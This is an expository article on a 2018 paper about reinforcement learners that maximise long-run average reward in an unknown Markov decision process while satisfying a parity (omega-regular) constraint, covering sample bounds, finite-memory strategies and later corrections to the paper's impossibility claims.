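# Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin on learning mean-payoff strategies under omega-regular constraints

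## What problem does the paper pose, and what does the learner know beforehand?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reactive synthesis, a branch of formal verification, constructs controllers that obey a logical specification however their environment behaves. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018) combine the two in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*. They ask how efficient online learning can be if the agent may only produce correct executions. "Online" means that the agent has no practice rounds and must learn during the one execution that counts.

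Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin give the example of a robot that must explore an unknown environment as fast as possible without ever colliding. Driving slowly makes collisions easier to avoid but wastes time wherever the way is clear. An ordinary learning algorithm would find the right speed by colliding a few times, which this robot is not allowed to do.

In outline, the agent can get as close as desired to the best average reward the requirement allows, with probability as close to one as desired, at least within a region where it can always get back to every state. The memory it needs depends on how strictly the requirement must hold.

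### The model and its two objectives

A Markov decision process (MDP) has finitely many states and actions. In each state the agent picks an available action, the process moves to a random next state according to fixed probabilities, and the agent receives a reward for the transition. A strategy, called a policy in reinforcement learning, is a rule for picking the next action, possibly at random, based on the history so far. A finite-memory strategy is one that a machine with finitely many memory states can carry out. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions.

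The quantity to maximise is the mean payoff, the long-run average reward per step. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards along a run, then

MP(run) = lim inf (n → ∞) of (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁) / n.

The mean payoff is defined with a lower limit because the averages of some runs never settle. The mean payoff of such a run is the lowest level to which its average keeps returning. No finite stretch of a run affects the mean payoff, so even a million steps of clumsy exploration don't lower it, provided that exploration stops or becomes rare enough.

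The correctness requirement is an omega-regular objective, a condition on infinite runs that a finite automaton can express. The paper uses parity objectives, which Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes*, describe as a canonical way to express such conditions. Each state has a number, called its priority, and a run satisfies the objective if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often along it is even.

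To encode "never crash", the designer makes the crash state inescapable and gives it priority 1, and gives every other state priority 0. After a crash, only priority 1 occurs, so the run fails. To encode "recharge again and again", the designer gives the charging station priority 0 and every other state priority 1. This second numbering enforces both requirements if the crash state, which has priority 1, is also made inescapable. Requirements that depend on the past, such as "every request gets an answer later", need an automaton that runs alongside the MDP and tracks open requests; its state becomes part of the MDP's state. The appeal for machine learning is that the designer can state the requirement in an unambiguous language. The usual alternative is to write a reward function by hand, which Kazemi, Perez and colleagues call tedious and error-prone in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning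 for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*.

A crash happens at a definite moment, but no finite history violates the requirement to recharge again and again. However long the robot has stayed away from the station, it could still return and satisfy the objective, so there is no single forbidden step to block.

Both objectives concern only the long run, so the analysis focuses on the sets of states where a run can end up. An end component is a set of states with a choice of allowed actions such that no allowed action can lead out of the set, and the agent can get from every state in it to every other using allowed actions. By a known lemma that Chatterjee and Doyen use, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability one under any strategy. An end component is good if its smallest priority is even, so an agent that keeps moving at random through all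 of a good end component satisfies the parity objective with probability one.

### A three-state example

The following MDP, modelled on one in the paper, has three states: a home, a good site and a bad site.

| From | Action | To | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home (priority 2) | a | Home | 1 | 0.5 |
| Home (priority 2) | b | Good site | x | 1 |
| Home (priority 2) | b | Bad site | 1 − x | 0 |
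| Good site (priority 0) | any | Home | 1 | 1 |
| Bad site (priority 1) | any | Home | 1 | 0 |

Each time the agent plays b, it takes two steps, and each step gives a reward of 1 if the agent goes through the good site and 0 if it goes through the bad one. Playing b forever therefore averages x per step, while playing a forever averages 0.5. Which is better depends on x, which the agent does not know.

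Under these priorities, the agent may visit the bad site infinitely often only if it also visits the good site infinitely often. An agent that always plays a encounters only priority 2, so every possible run satisfies the objective and the strategy satisfies it *surely*. An agent that always plays b satisfies the objective *almost surely*, meaning that the runs that satisfy it have probability one. If x is 0.6, for example, ten bad outings in a row have probability 0.4¹⁰, about one in ten thousand, and an endless series of them has probability zero. But a run on which every outing goes to the bad site is still possible, and its smallest recurring priority is 1, so the strategy does not satisfy the objective surely.

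Satisfying the objective surely differs from satisfying it almost surely only by an event of probability zero, but the difference changes which problems have a solution. Without action a, no strategy satisfies the objective surely, while playing b forever still satisfies it almost surely. The difference also affects how the agent may learn, because an agent that needs a sure guarantee cannot rely on a favourable outcome eventually occurring, even if it does so with probability one.

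In the example, home alone with action a is a good end component whose smallest priority is 2, and all three states with all actions form another, whose smallest priority is 0. Home and the good site without the bad one do not form an end component, since b can always lead out. If the good site had priority 2 instead of 0, the three states would still form an end component, but not a good one. Home with action a would remain a good end component inside it.

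The benchmark for reward is the best expected mean payoff of an agent that knows all probabilities and rewards, which here is the larger of x and 0.5. A strategy is ε-optimal with probability 1−γ if, with at least that probability, its run's mean payoff is at most ε below the benchmark. The designer can choose any positive ε and γ, however small.

### What the agent knows, and what each piece is for

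Before the first step, the agent knows the states, the actions, the priorities and the exact support, which is the list of transitions with non-zero probability. It also knows a lower bound π_min on those probabilities and that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. It does not know the probabilities themselves or the individual rewards. It learns a transition's reward by taking the transition once, because that reward never varies. In the example, the agent knows that b leads to the good or the bad site, each with a probability of at least 0.01, say, but it does not know x or the reward for any action.

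Křetínský and colleagues place this setting halfway between verification, where the model is fully known, and reinforcement learning, where it is fully unknown. They consider it natural for systems that are incompletely specified or whose possible behaviours have already been observed, and for models whose stated probabilities are not fully trusted.

Most of the correctness guarantee depends on the support. All MDPs with the same support have the same end components, so the agent can compute these in advance. It can also compute which states to avoid, namely those from which no strategy can guarantee the parity objective. For the remaining states, it can prepare a fallback strategy that satisfies the objective whatever the probabilities are. Under the sure requirement, the agent treats chance as an opponent who may choose any transition in the support, which turns the problem into a two-player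 parity game without probabilities. Known algorithms solve such games in quasi-polynomial time, slightly worse than polynomial, and produce a fallback that needs no memory and works from every remaining state. For the almost-sure requirement, polynomial-time graph algorithms compute such a fallback. In the example, the fallback is "always play a", which the agent knows before its first step.

Some knowledge of this kind seems unavoidable. In an entirely unknown system, the first action might lead to a violation, so no agent can ensure any safety property, as Křetínský, Michel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Finite-Memory Near-Optimal Learning for Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run Average Reward*. For learning without a parity objective, that later paper relaxes the assumption to a list of transitions that must exist and a list of those that may. The learner needs to know the support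 mainly because of the constraint, since the average reward alone can be learned with much less knowledge. Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022) compute the mean payoff of an unknown MDP to a chosen accuracy and confidence from a lower bound on the transition probabilities, without any knowledge of the state space.

The agent uses the bound π_min to determine how long it has to explore. The argument for the bound comes from statistical model checking, which tests properties of a system on sampled runs. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, consider a system without choices in which a run has been moving back and forth between two states, t and u. The run may be stuck there, or u may have an exit to the goal that the run has not yet taken. If that exit exists, the run will eventually take it, and the probability of reaching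 the goal is one instead of one half. But the exit's probability could be arbitrarily small, so no number of observations can rule it out. Suppose, however, that every transition has a probability of at least 0.01. After 500 visits to each state, the probability of having missed an exit is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7 per cent, so one can say with 99 per cent confidence that the run is stuck.

In the setting of Křetínský and colleagues, the agent already knows which exits exist, but it still needs π_min to tell how many steps it must take to have tried them all often enough to trust its estimates. Daca and colleagues call this bound a light assumption in many realistic cases. For chemical reactions, limits on the rates are typically known, and for a model written in the language of PRISM, a standard verification tool, one can infer the bound from the model's text. For a robot in an open environment,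 the source of the bound is less obvious. A very small π_min is the cautious choice there, but it makes the agent explore for longer.

The limits on the rewards play a smaller role. They cap how much reward the agent can lose during any stretch of exploration, so it can calculate how many good steps make up for the loss, and they give ε a fixed scale.

The consequences of a wrong assumption depend on which one is wrong. An error in the support puts the parity guarantee at risk. Suppose that action a has a small chance of leading to an inescapable state of priority 1 and the list omits this transition. Then the fallback can violate the objective, and the agent cannot detect the danger from what it computed beforehand. Listing a transition that never occurs is harmless to sure satisfaction, because the fallback satisfies the objective even against an opponent who can choose any listed transition.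 However, this error can break almost-sure satisfaction. If x is really 0, an agent that plays b forever because it expects to reach the good site eventually violates the objective with certainty. A π_min that is too high does not affect parity in either version, but the agent may stop exploring too early and lose the guarantee on the average reward.

### Earlier work with known probabilities

*Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) had already introduced the problem of combining a hard guarantee with good average performance, calling it "beyond worst case" synthesis. In one of its examples, a commuter must reach work within 60 minutes whatever happens and wants a short journey on average. The car takes 33 minutes on average but can exceed the limit in heavy traffic. The bicycle always meets the limit and averages 45 minutes. A better strategy than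 cycling is to try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and cycle. This never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37. The strategy needs memory because it has to count delays, although either goal alone can be achieved without memory.

Here both the guarantee and the goal are numerical. Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017) extended the approach to parity objectives. Chatterjee and Doyen had already combined an almost-sure parity objective with a threshold on the mean payoff. They showed that one can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable strategy exists, though it may need infinite memory.

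In the closest predecessor, *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* (2016), Almagor, Kupferman and Velner require parity to hold surely and minimise the expected average cost. They explain why a yes-or-no constraint is harder to combine with optimisation than a numerical one. An agent with two numerical goals can switch between them forever, making up for its neglect of each in turn, but under a parity constraint the endless switching may itself violate the constraint. In the three-state example, an agent that retreats to a after each bad outing and later tries b again could meet the bad site infinitely often and never meet the good one.

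So an optimal strategy need not exist. In an MDP that Almagor and colleagues construct, every finite-memory strategy that surely satisfies parity has an average cost of 10. A strategy with infinite memory can try the low-cost behaviour for longer and longer before abandoning it, and so bring the expected cost as close to 1 as desired, but no strategy reaches 1. This holds even though their agent knows every probability and cost in advance. The agent of Křetínský and colleagues has to learn them while acting, with the parity objective in force from the first step.

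## How does the learner reach a near-optimal average reward without a constraint?

Křetínský and colleagues first solve the case where there is no parity objective and the whole MDP is a single end component, so the agent can get from any state to any other. This means the agent can recover from any mistake. The best expected mean payoff, Val, is the same from every state, because the agent can first travel to a better starting state, and a finite trip does not affect a long-run average. They later build their constrained strategies from the same parts.

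An agent that knew every probability and reward could compute an optimal strategy that needs no memory and always picks the same action in the same state. The learner has to estimate the probabilities, compute an optimal strategy for the estimated model and follow it. This works only if a strategy computed from slightly wrong estimates is still near-optimal, and if the learner can calculate in advance how long it will take to make the estimates accurate enough.

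### How accurate the model has to be

Small errors in the probabilities can cause large errors in a long-run average. For example, a process might earn 0 per step in one state and 1 per step in another, moving from the first to the second with probability p and back with probability q. In the long run it spends p/(p + q) of its time in the second state, so if p and q are both 0.001, the average reward is 0.5. An agent that estimates p as 0.002 would predict 0.67, and one that estimates it as 0 would predict 0, though both estimates are off by only 0.001. The effect depends on the size of the error relative to the probability itself, and the worst case is wrongly estimating a probability as zero.

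The robustness lemma of Křetínský and colleagues therefore has a condition on the support as well as on the size of the errors. Let |Q| be the number of states. Suppose that the model has the same support as the real MDP, that each estimated reward is within ε/4 of the true one, and that each estimated probability is within

η = ε · π_min / (24 |Q|)

of the true one. Then every memoryless deterministic strategy that is optimal in the model has an expected mean payoff in the real MDP of at least Val − ε. The bound π_min appears in the formula because dividing an absolute error by π_min gives an upper limit on the relative error.

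The proof combines results by Eilon Solan and Krishnendu Chatterjee, which imply that the optimal values of the model and the real MDP differ by at most ε/2. The strategy can lose another ε/2 when the agent uses it in the real MDP instead of the model, for a total loss of at most ε. In his lecture notes *Partially Known MDPs* (2021), Pérez explains where such bounds come from. For discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, the value of a fixed strategy is a quotient of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, each with degree at most |Q| and no negative coefficients. If every probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + d, the quotient changes by a factor of at most (1 + d) to the power 2|Q|, which is about 1 + 2|Q|d for small d. The result for average rewards follows as the discounting vanishes. Pérez uses a loose upper bound on this expression, so his version of the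 lemma requires a precision that shrinks exponentially with the number of states, while the precision in the 2018 lemma shrinks only linearly.

### How long the agent has to explore

To collect data, the agent picks uniformly at random among the available actions and counts where each one leads. Every use of an action in a state gives one sample for that state-action pair. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, says that after k samples an observed frequency is off by η or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2kη²). With |A| actions there are at most |Q|²|A| probabilities to estimate. The agent accepts a risk of γ/2 that any of them is off, which requires

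k = (ln(4|Q|²|A|) − ln γ) / (2η²)

samples of each pair.

The other γ/2 covers the risk that some state-action pair gets too few samples. The shortest path from one state to another has at most |Q| − 1 steps. At each step, the agent picks the right action with probability at least 1/|A|, and the process then takes the right transition with probability at least π_min. When the agent arrives, it must also pick the action it lacks data on. So in any stretch of |Q| steps it samples a given pair with probability at least μ = (π_min/|A|)^|Q|, and it needs at least k/μ such stretches.

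The table works this out for two actions and π_min = ε = γ = 0.1.

| Quantity | 3 states | 10 states |
|---|---|---|
| Precision η | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Samples per pair, k | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁹ |
| Chance μ of sampling a given pair in \|Q\| steps | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Exploring steps, at least | 4 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10²³ |

At a million steps per second, the agent would explore for 47 days with three states and for more than eight billion years with ten. The number of samples per pair grows roughly with the square of the number of states, but the time to collect them grows exponentially.

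This is a worst-case bound, and for many MDPs it is far higher than necessary. In the three-state example with the good and the bad site, the agent only has to find out whether x is above 0.5. By the same inequality, its estimate after 150 outings is within 0.1 of the true value with probability 0.9, and an error of that size lowers the average reward by at most 0.1. Random exploration takes about 450 steps to complete 150 outings.

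The exponential growth is unavoidable in some MDPs, however. One example is a corridor of length n in which each step forward succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise sends the agent back to the start. Even an agent that knows the way needs more than 10ⁿ steps on average to get through, and a learner has to make the trip if the best reward may lie at the far end. Most MDPs are not like this, but the bound does not take that into account. Newer work measures the difficulty by the diameter D, the expected travel time between the two states that are farthest apart, under the quickest strategy. In the three-state example, D is 20 if x is 0.1.

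Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, analyse the same plan of estimating the model and then solving it. They prove that on the order of |Q||A|·D·log(|Q||A|/γ)/ε² samples are enough, and that no learner that fixes its sample numbers in advance can use fewer, up to a constant factor. But their learner may sample any action in any state, whereas an online agent must first reach that state. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, give an algorithm for the online case whose number of samples scales with |Q||A|·D²/ε². For the three-state example with x = 0.1, this is 240,000 samples, ignoring constants, compared with four trillion in the table. An explorer of this kind could presumably replace the random one, since the robustness lemma does not depend on how the agent collected its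 data.

Researchers in verification have found the same gap between guaranteed and actual running times. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) report in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* that earlier methods with such guarantees needed longer than the age of the universe even for a handful of states. Their algorithm, which estimates the probability of reaching a goal, often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022) ran their algorithm for the mean payoff on standard benchmarks in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*. However, statistical model checking can restart the system many times, which an agent with a single run cannot do.

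### Exploring once, or again and again

The simplest learner explores once, for the number of steps given by the bound, and then follows the optimal strategy of its learned model forever. The model is accurate enough with probability at least 1 − γ, in which case the robustness lemma implies that the strategy's average reward is near-optimal.

The lemma only concerns the expected mean payoff, while Křetínský and colleagues want a guarantee about the actual run. A strategy that can settle in either of two separate regions, one worth 0 and the other worth 1, might have an expected mean payoff of 0.5 even though no run earns 0.5. The learner therefore chooses an optimal strategy that can settle in only one region. Such a strategy always exists in a single end component, and almost every run under it has a mean payoff equal to the expected one. The strategy is therefore ε-optimal with probability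 1−γ.

The learner also needs only finite memory. The only obstacle is that rewards can be arbitrary fractions, of which there are infinitely many, so the learner rounds them to a fixed number of digits. Exploration then has finitely many possible outcomes, and a machine can store in advance which strategy to follow after each one.

An agent with infinite memory can reach Val itself with probability one. In each round it first explores, then exploits by following the best strategy for its current model. It keeps all its data, and both phases get longer from round to round. The exploiting phase must be long enough for the process to settle into its long-run behaviour, and for the agent to make up for its poor rewards so far and build up a reserve of reward for the next exploring phase. Suppose Val is 0.75 and the agent has spent 1,000 steps earning nothing. If it now earns 0.70 per step, it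 needs 13,000 more steps to bring its overall average up to 0.65. As the target moves closer to Val, the ratio of exploiting to exploring steps grows, and the share of the run spent exploring tends to zero.

Křetínský and colleagues choose the lengths so that, for every round i ≥ 1, the average reward since the start of the run stays above Val − 2⁻ⁱ throughout the round with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. A round is bad if the average drops lower than that. The probabilities of a bad round are at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so the expected number of bad rounds is at most one. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the number of bad rounds is then finite with probability one, since a positive chance of infinitely many would make the expected number infinite. After the last bad round, the average stays above Val − 2⁻ⁱ in every round i, so its lower limit is at least Val.

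The agent never learns whether it has already had its last bad round. It also has to store ever larger counts, so no finite machine can carry out this strategy.

### A claim about finite memory, and its correction

Křetínský and colleagues also argued that no finite-memory strategy can do better than the first strategy. Their Proposition 9 states that no finite-memory strategy can be ε-optimal with probability one in every MDP that fits the agent's prior knowledge. They reasoned that a finite memory can hold only an imprecise model, which always has some probability of being badly wrong. They used the proposition again to argue that one of their results under a parity constraint is the best possible.

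Křetínský, Michel and colleagues showed in 2020 that the claim is false. The reasoning holds for an agent that learns one model and keeps it, but an agent can also explore for a fixed number of steps, exploit for a fixed number of steps, then discard everything it has learnt and start again. The researchers call this strategy forgetful. It needs only finite memory because the agent never stores more than one round of data.

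The agent discards even good data so that a bad model lowers the reward for only one round. Over an infinite run the agent will draw a bad model infinitely often, but these rounds make up a small and stable share of the total. Suppose that 4 per cent of the rounds have a bad model, that exploring takes up 4 per cent of each round, and that the strategies from good models lose 0.02. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss is at most 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.1. An agent that explores only once has the same 4 per cent risk of drawing a bad model, but if it does, the loss lasts for the whole run.

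The proof in the *Supplementary Material for “Finite-Memory Near-Optimal Learning for Markov Decision Processes”* first shows that one can compute phase lengths for which every round has an expected average of at least Val − ε. The agent's finite memory and the MDP together form a finite Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Because the agent keeps exploring the whole end component and returning to a blank memory, the chain has only one region in which it can settle. With probability one, the average along a run of such a chain equals the long-run expected average, so the run's mean payoff is at least Val − ε.

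Finite memory is still not enough for exact optimality, as the three-state example shows. Playing a forever earns 0.5 there, and playing b forever earns x. When x is 0.25, a strategy with n memory states may have a possible run containing n + 1 consecutive visits to home at which the agent plays a with certainty. The agent must be in the same memory state at two of these visits, and since nothing random happens between them, it will repeat the cycle and play a forever. The history that led there is also possible if x is 0.75, so in that MDP the agent gets stuck with 0.5 with positive probability. If no such run exists, the agent has some minimum positive chance of playing b in every n + 1 consecutive visits to home. It therefore keeps playing b a fixed share of the time, which holds its average below 0.5 when x is 0.25.

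The same argument shows that any finite-memory strategy has regret that grows at least linearly with the number of steps in at least one candidate MDP. Regret, the usual performance measure in online learning, is the gap between T·Val and the expected total reward after T steps. Good learning algorithms keep it sublinear, so that the loss per step goes to zero. A finite-memory strategy that did this in every candidate MDP would be exactly optimal with probability one, which is impossible. The result does not apply to UCRL2, a standard algorithm for average rewards, because it updates its statistics forever and so uses unbounded memory.

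Křetínský, Michel and colleagues conclude that a finite-memory learner should aim for near-optimality with high probability rather than low regret. The two aims are fairly separate. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) notes that for average rewards there is no general way to turn a regret bound into a bound on the samples needed to find a near-optimal strategy. The restriction to finite memory may matter little in practice. A 64-bit counter can count more than 10¹⁹ steps, so an ordinary computer can keep updating its statistics for as long as anyone is likely to run it. The forgetful strategy's linear regret can also be small, since the designer chooses ε.

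### Simulations and a partly known support

Křetínský, Michel and colleagues also simulated the forgetful strategy, using three rounds of 1,000 exploring steps and 10,000 exploiting steps, far fewer than in the theory. Their first MDP offers the same choice as the three-state example, with x = 0.75. In all 50 runs the agent identified the better action in every round, and it earned 0.739 per step on average, 98.6 per cent of the optimum. Exploration accounts for the gap. Both actions in this MDP take two steps, so choosing at random earns 0.625 per step. Averaging 1,000 steps at 0.625 with 10,000 at 0.75 gives 0.739. More rounds of the same lengths would not close the gap, so regret would grow linearly.

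In the second MDP, the agent can earn 0.1 per step in its starting state, or 1 per step in another state that it can reach only through a transition with probability 0.001. Most of the 150 runs never took that transition while exploring, and the average reward was 0.262. Exploration phases as long as the theory requires for the given π_min would bring the average reward as close to 1 as desired. The short phases worked in the first MDP because it has no rare transitions.

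In a modal MDP, as the 2020 paper calls it, the agent knows only which transitions must exist and which may exist, so it can no longer be certain of the end components. It can compute two substitutes in polynomial time. A possible end component is one the agent could stay inside and fully explore if the uncertain transitions turn out favourably. A safe end component is one the agent cannot leave, and in which it can always return to its starting state, whichever uncertain transitions exist.

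Each substitute leads to a version of the forgetful strategy. An agent that explores the whole possible component may fall out of it, perhaps several times. With probability one, its mean payoff is at most ε below the best possible in the end component where it finally stays. An agent that keeps to the safe component avoids this risk, and with probability one its mean payoff is within ε of the best it can achieve while staying there.

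Both guarantees can leave the agent far below the best achievable average reward, which is 0.9 in a five-state example. There, an agent that explores the possible component eventually enters a state that it cannot leave and where the reward is 0.1. The cautious agent approaches an average of 0.3, and it averaged 0.284 in the simulations. It never discovers that 0.9 is achievable, because it would have to pass through a state from which it might not be able to return.

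## What can be guaranteed once the constraint must hold?

Under a parity constraint, exploration can be dangerous even where the agent can always return. In the three-state example, an agent that keeps trying action b may reach only the bad site. Křetínský and colleagues therefore take the learners from the unconstrained case and add rules for when to stop exploring, where to settle and when to switch to the fallback.

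The table lists their guarantees, which hold for any positive ε and γ. The benchmark is now the best expected mean payoff of an agent that knows the whole MDP and satisfies the parity objective surely or almost surely, as required. "Optimal" means that the run's mean payoff is at least the benchmark. The entry in parentheses is an inference from later work, explained below.

| Parity holds | Where | Mean payoff | Memory | Impossible in some MDPs |
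|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely | Good end component | Optimal with probability 1−γ | Infinite | Optimal with probability one |
| Surely | Any single end component | ε-optimal with probability 1−γ | Infinite | ε-optimal with probability one; optimal with probability arbitrarily close to one |
| Almost surely | Good end component | Optimal with probability one | Infinite | – |
| Almost surely | Good end component | ε-optimal with probability 1−γ (with restarts: probability one) | Finite | Optimal with probability one |
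| Almost surely | Any single end component | ε-optimal with probability 1−γ | Finite | Same as for sure parity |
| Surely | Several end components | ε-optimal for the component where the run ends, with probability 1−γ | Infinite | Same as for a single one |
| Almost surely | Several end components | ε-optimal for the component where the run ends, with probability 1−γ | Finite | Same as for a single one |

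In a good end component, the benchmark equals Val, the best value without any constraint. The agent must visit a state with the smallest even priority infinitely often, but it can do so more and more rarely. If it visits around steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the visits take up a vanishing share of the run and don't lower the long-run average.

### Sure satisfaction and the rule for giving up

Suppose that x is 0.8 in the three-state example, so b averages 0.8 per step and a averages 0.5. The agent plays b and counts its outings to the bad site since it last reached the good site. If the first three outings all lead to the bad site, it plays a forever. Each visit to the good site raises this limit by one, so the agent allows four bad outings in a row after the first visit, five after the second, and so on.

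Every possible run under this rule satisfies the objective. If the agent gives up, it sees only priority 2 from then on. If it never gives up, it must keep reaching the good site because each limit is finite, so it sees priority 0 infinitely often.

The agent is also unlikely to give up. It reaches the first limit with probability 0.2³, the second with probability at most 0.2⁴, and so on. These add up to at most

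0.2³ + 0.2⁴ + 0.2⁵ + … = 0.2³ / (1 − 0.2) = 0.01.

With probability at least 0.99, then, the agent plays b forever and its run averages 0.8.

The limit on failures in a row has to rise over time, because an agent with a fixed limit will eventually give up with probability one, and the mean payoff of the infinite run is then 0.5. On average, this happens after about 155 outings with a limit of three and about 12 million with a limit of ten, which may be enough for a real machine.

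Every finite-memory strategy has the same problem here. If a machine with n memory states allowed more than n failed outings in a row, it would repeat a memory state, as in the earlier argument against exact optimality. It could then repeat the same cycle of failures forever and violate the objective. So after at most n failures in a row, the agent must never play b again. If the agent keeps playing b, such a streak occurs with probability one, so its mean payoff is 0.5 with probability one.

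The limits of three, four and five rely on x being 0.8, which the agent doesn't know. If it knows only that x is at least 0.01, it has to allow for a failure probability as high as 0.99. Starting with a limit of 917 keeps the total probability of giving up below 0.01, since 0.99⁹¹⁷ / 0.01 is just under 0.01.

The general strategy uses the infinite-memory learner, which explores and exploits in ever longer phases. The agent checks whether exploration reaches a state with the smallest even priority. In any |Q| exploring steps, it reaches a given state with at least the probability μ from the unconstrained case, so it can calculate how many steps will reduce the probability of missing the state to at most 2⁻ᵏ. In their seminar slides, Křetínský and colleagues describe a schedule in which k starts at K₀ and increases by one after each period in which the agent reaches such a state. The total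 probability of giving up is then at most 2⁻ᴷ⁰ + 2⁻ᴷ⁰⁻¹ + …, or twice 2⁻ᴷ⁰.

K₀ = 8 is enough for γ = 0.01. With three states, two actions and π_min = 0.1, the first period has about 133,000 exploring steps, and each later period has about 17,000 more than the one before. If the agent misses the required state for a whole period, it switches to the fallback forever. The reward under the fallback may be poor, but the agent switches with probability at most γ. Otherwise it continues as if there were no constraint and reaches Val exactly.

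### Why probability one is out of reach

In the three-state example, every outing on one possible run goes to the bad site. A strategy that satisfies the objective surely, that is, on every run, must stop playing b at some point on this run, say after n failures. If x is 0.8, n failures in a row have a small but positive probability, 0.2ⁿ, and the agent then plays a forever and earns 0.5 instead of 0.8. A strategy that picks its actions at random has the same problem, because there must still be some possible finite history of failures after which it never plays b again. Otherwise the failures could be extended step by step into an endless run that violates the objective.

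The same argument applies to an agent that knows x exactly, so that agent must also give up with positive probability. The loss therefore comes from the sure constraint, not from learning.

Not every MDP has this problem. Suppose a robot must recharge again and again, and its fallback always leads to the charging station within a bounded number of steps, whatever the random outcomes. The robot can explore for a while, follow the fallback until it has recharged, and then resume. Every interruption ends with a visit to the required state, so the robot never has to stop exploring for good. With longer and longer phases between visits, it can satisfy the objective surely and still reach Val with probability one. The three-state example is harder because its fallback, "always play a", satisfies the objective through priority 2 and never reaches the good site.

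### End components that are not good

If the smallest priority in the end component is odd, the agent cannot keep exploring all of it and has to settle in a good end component inside it. One always exists if the agent can satisfy the objective from every state, because the states it visits infinitely often under the fallback strategy form such a component.

The benchmark is the value of the best good component inside. Almost every run ends up in some end component, and if the run satisfies the objective, this component is good. The expected mean payoff of a correct strategy is therefore a weighted average of its mean payoffs in good components, so it can't exceed the value of the best one. The benchmark can be well below Val. If the good site in the three-state example had priority 2 instead of 0, the only good component would be home with action a, and the benchmark would fall from 0.8 to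 0.5.

Under the sure constraint, the strategy has three stages:

1. The agent explores the whole end component for a fixed number of steps, until its model is accurate enough with probability at least 1 − γ/4.
2. It picks the good component with the highest value in its model and continues to move at random until it gets there. It sets a time limit that it meets with probability at least 1 − γ/4.
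3. Inside the chosen component, it follows the strategy with the rule for giving up, with γ/4 as the permitted risk.

If the agent has not seen every transition on its list by the end of the first stage, or if it misses the time limit in the second, it follows the fallback forever. The three risks add up to less than γ. Visiting states with odd priorities in the first two stages does not violate the constraint, because these stages are finite.

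The guarantee is weaker than in a good component because a mistake in the choice of component can be permanent. Křetínský and colleagues show this with a five-state example, in which a middle state with priority 1 connects a left and a right region, each with two states of priority 2. An agent that passes through the middle state infinitely often violates the objective, so it must eventually choose one region and stay there.

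Suppose the average reward in each region depends on unknown probabilities, and is 0.5 in the left region and 0.1 in the right. For small ε, an ε-optimal agent must, after some finite history, stay on the left forever with positive probability. Now change only the probabilities in the right region, so that its average reward is 0.9. The same history is still possible because the support hasn't changed. After it, the agent makes the same observations as before while it stays on the left, so it still stays there forever with positive probability. It then earns 0.5 when it could have earned 0.9. Hence no strategy is ε-optimal with probability one in both MDPs, however much memory it has.

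Exact optimality is harder still, because the values of the two regions can be arbitrarily close. The agent can't reliably find out which value is higher before it has to commit to a region, so it can't be exactly optimal with probability arbitrarily close to one. In Proposition 15, Křetínský and colleagues make the stronger claim that for every γ between 0 and 1, each strategy is exactly optimal with probability below 1 − γ in some MDP. This claim is too strong when γ is above one half. An agent can toss a fair coin to choose a region and then learn to play optimally there, which is safe because all states in the region have priority 2. Whatever the values are, it picks a best region with probability at least one half.

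### Almost-sure satisfaction

If the objective only has to hold almost surely, the agent in a good end component needs no rule for giving up, because the infinite-memory learner from the unconstrained case already satisfies the objective. In each exploring phase, the learner takes at least |Q| steps, so it reaches a state with the smallest even priority with probability at least μ. There are infinitely many phases, so it reaches such a state infinitely often with probability one. It also achieves the optimal mean payoff, Val, with probability one.

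A finite-memory agent can learn a model once and then alternate forever between a fixed number of exploiting steps and |Q| random steps. It needs the random steps because the most profitable strategy may avoid the state that the objective requires. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step at work and nothing at the charging station. If it loses at most ten steps' reward per interruption, including the return to work, then 990 working steps between interruptions keep the loss to at most 1 per cent. The random steps reach the station with positive probability each time, so the robot recharges infinitely often with probability one.

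This strategy is ε-optimal only with probability 1−γ, because the agent may learn a bad model and keep it. Křetínský and colleagues argued that finite memory allows nothing better, but their argument relied on the impossibility claim that Křetínský, Michel and colleagues refuted in 2020.

Neither paper states what the correction implies for the parity result, but one can infer that a finite-memory agent can do better here too. The forgetful strategy discards its model after every round and explores the whole end component again in the next. If the component is good and each exploring phase has at least |Q| steps, the agent reaches a state with the smallest even priority infinitely often with probability one. It therefore satisfies the parity objective and is ε-optimal, both with probability one, using only finite memory.

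The improvement doesn't extend to end components that are not good. In these, the agent again explores for a fixed time, picks the good component that looks best, moves at random until it arrives, and then follows a finite-memory strategy inside. It needs no time limit for reaching the component, because it arrives with probability one. Restarting the learning inside the chosen component would protect the agent from a bad model of that component, but not from having chosen the wrong one. The example with the two regions applies here too, and infinite memory doesn't help.

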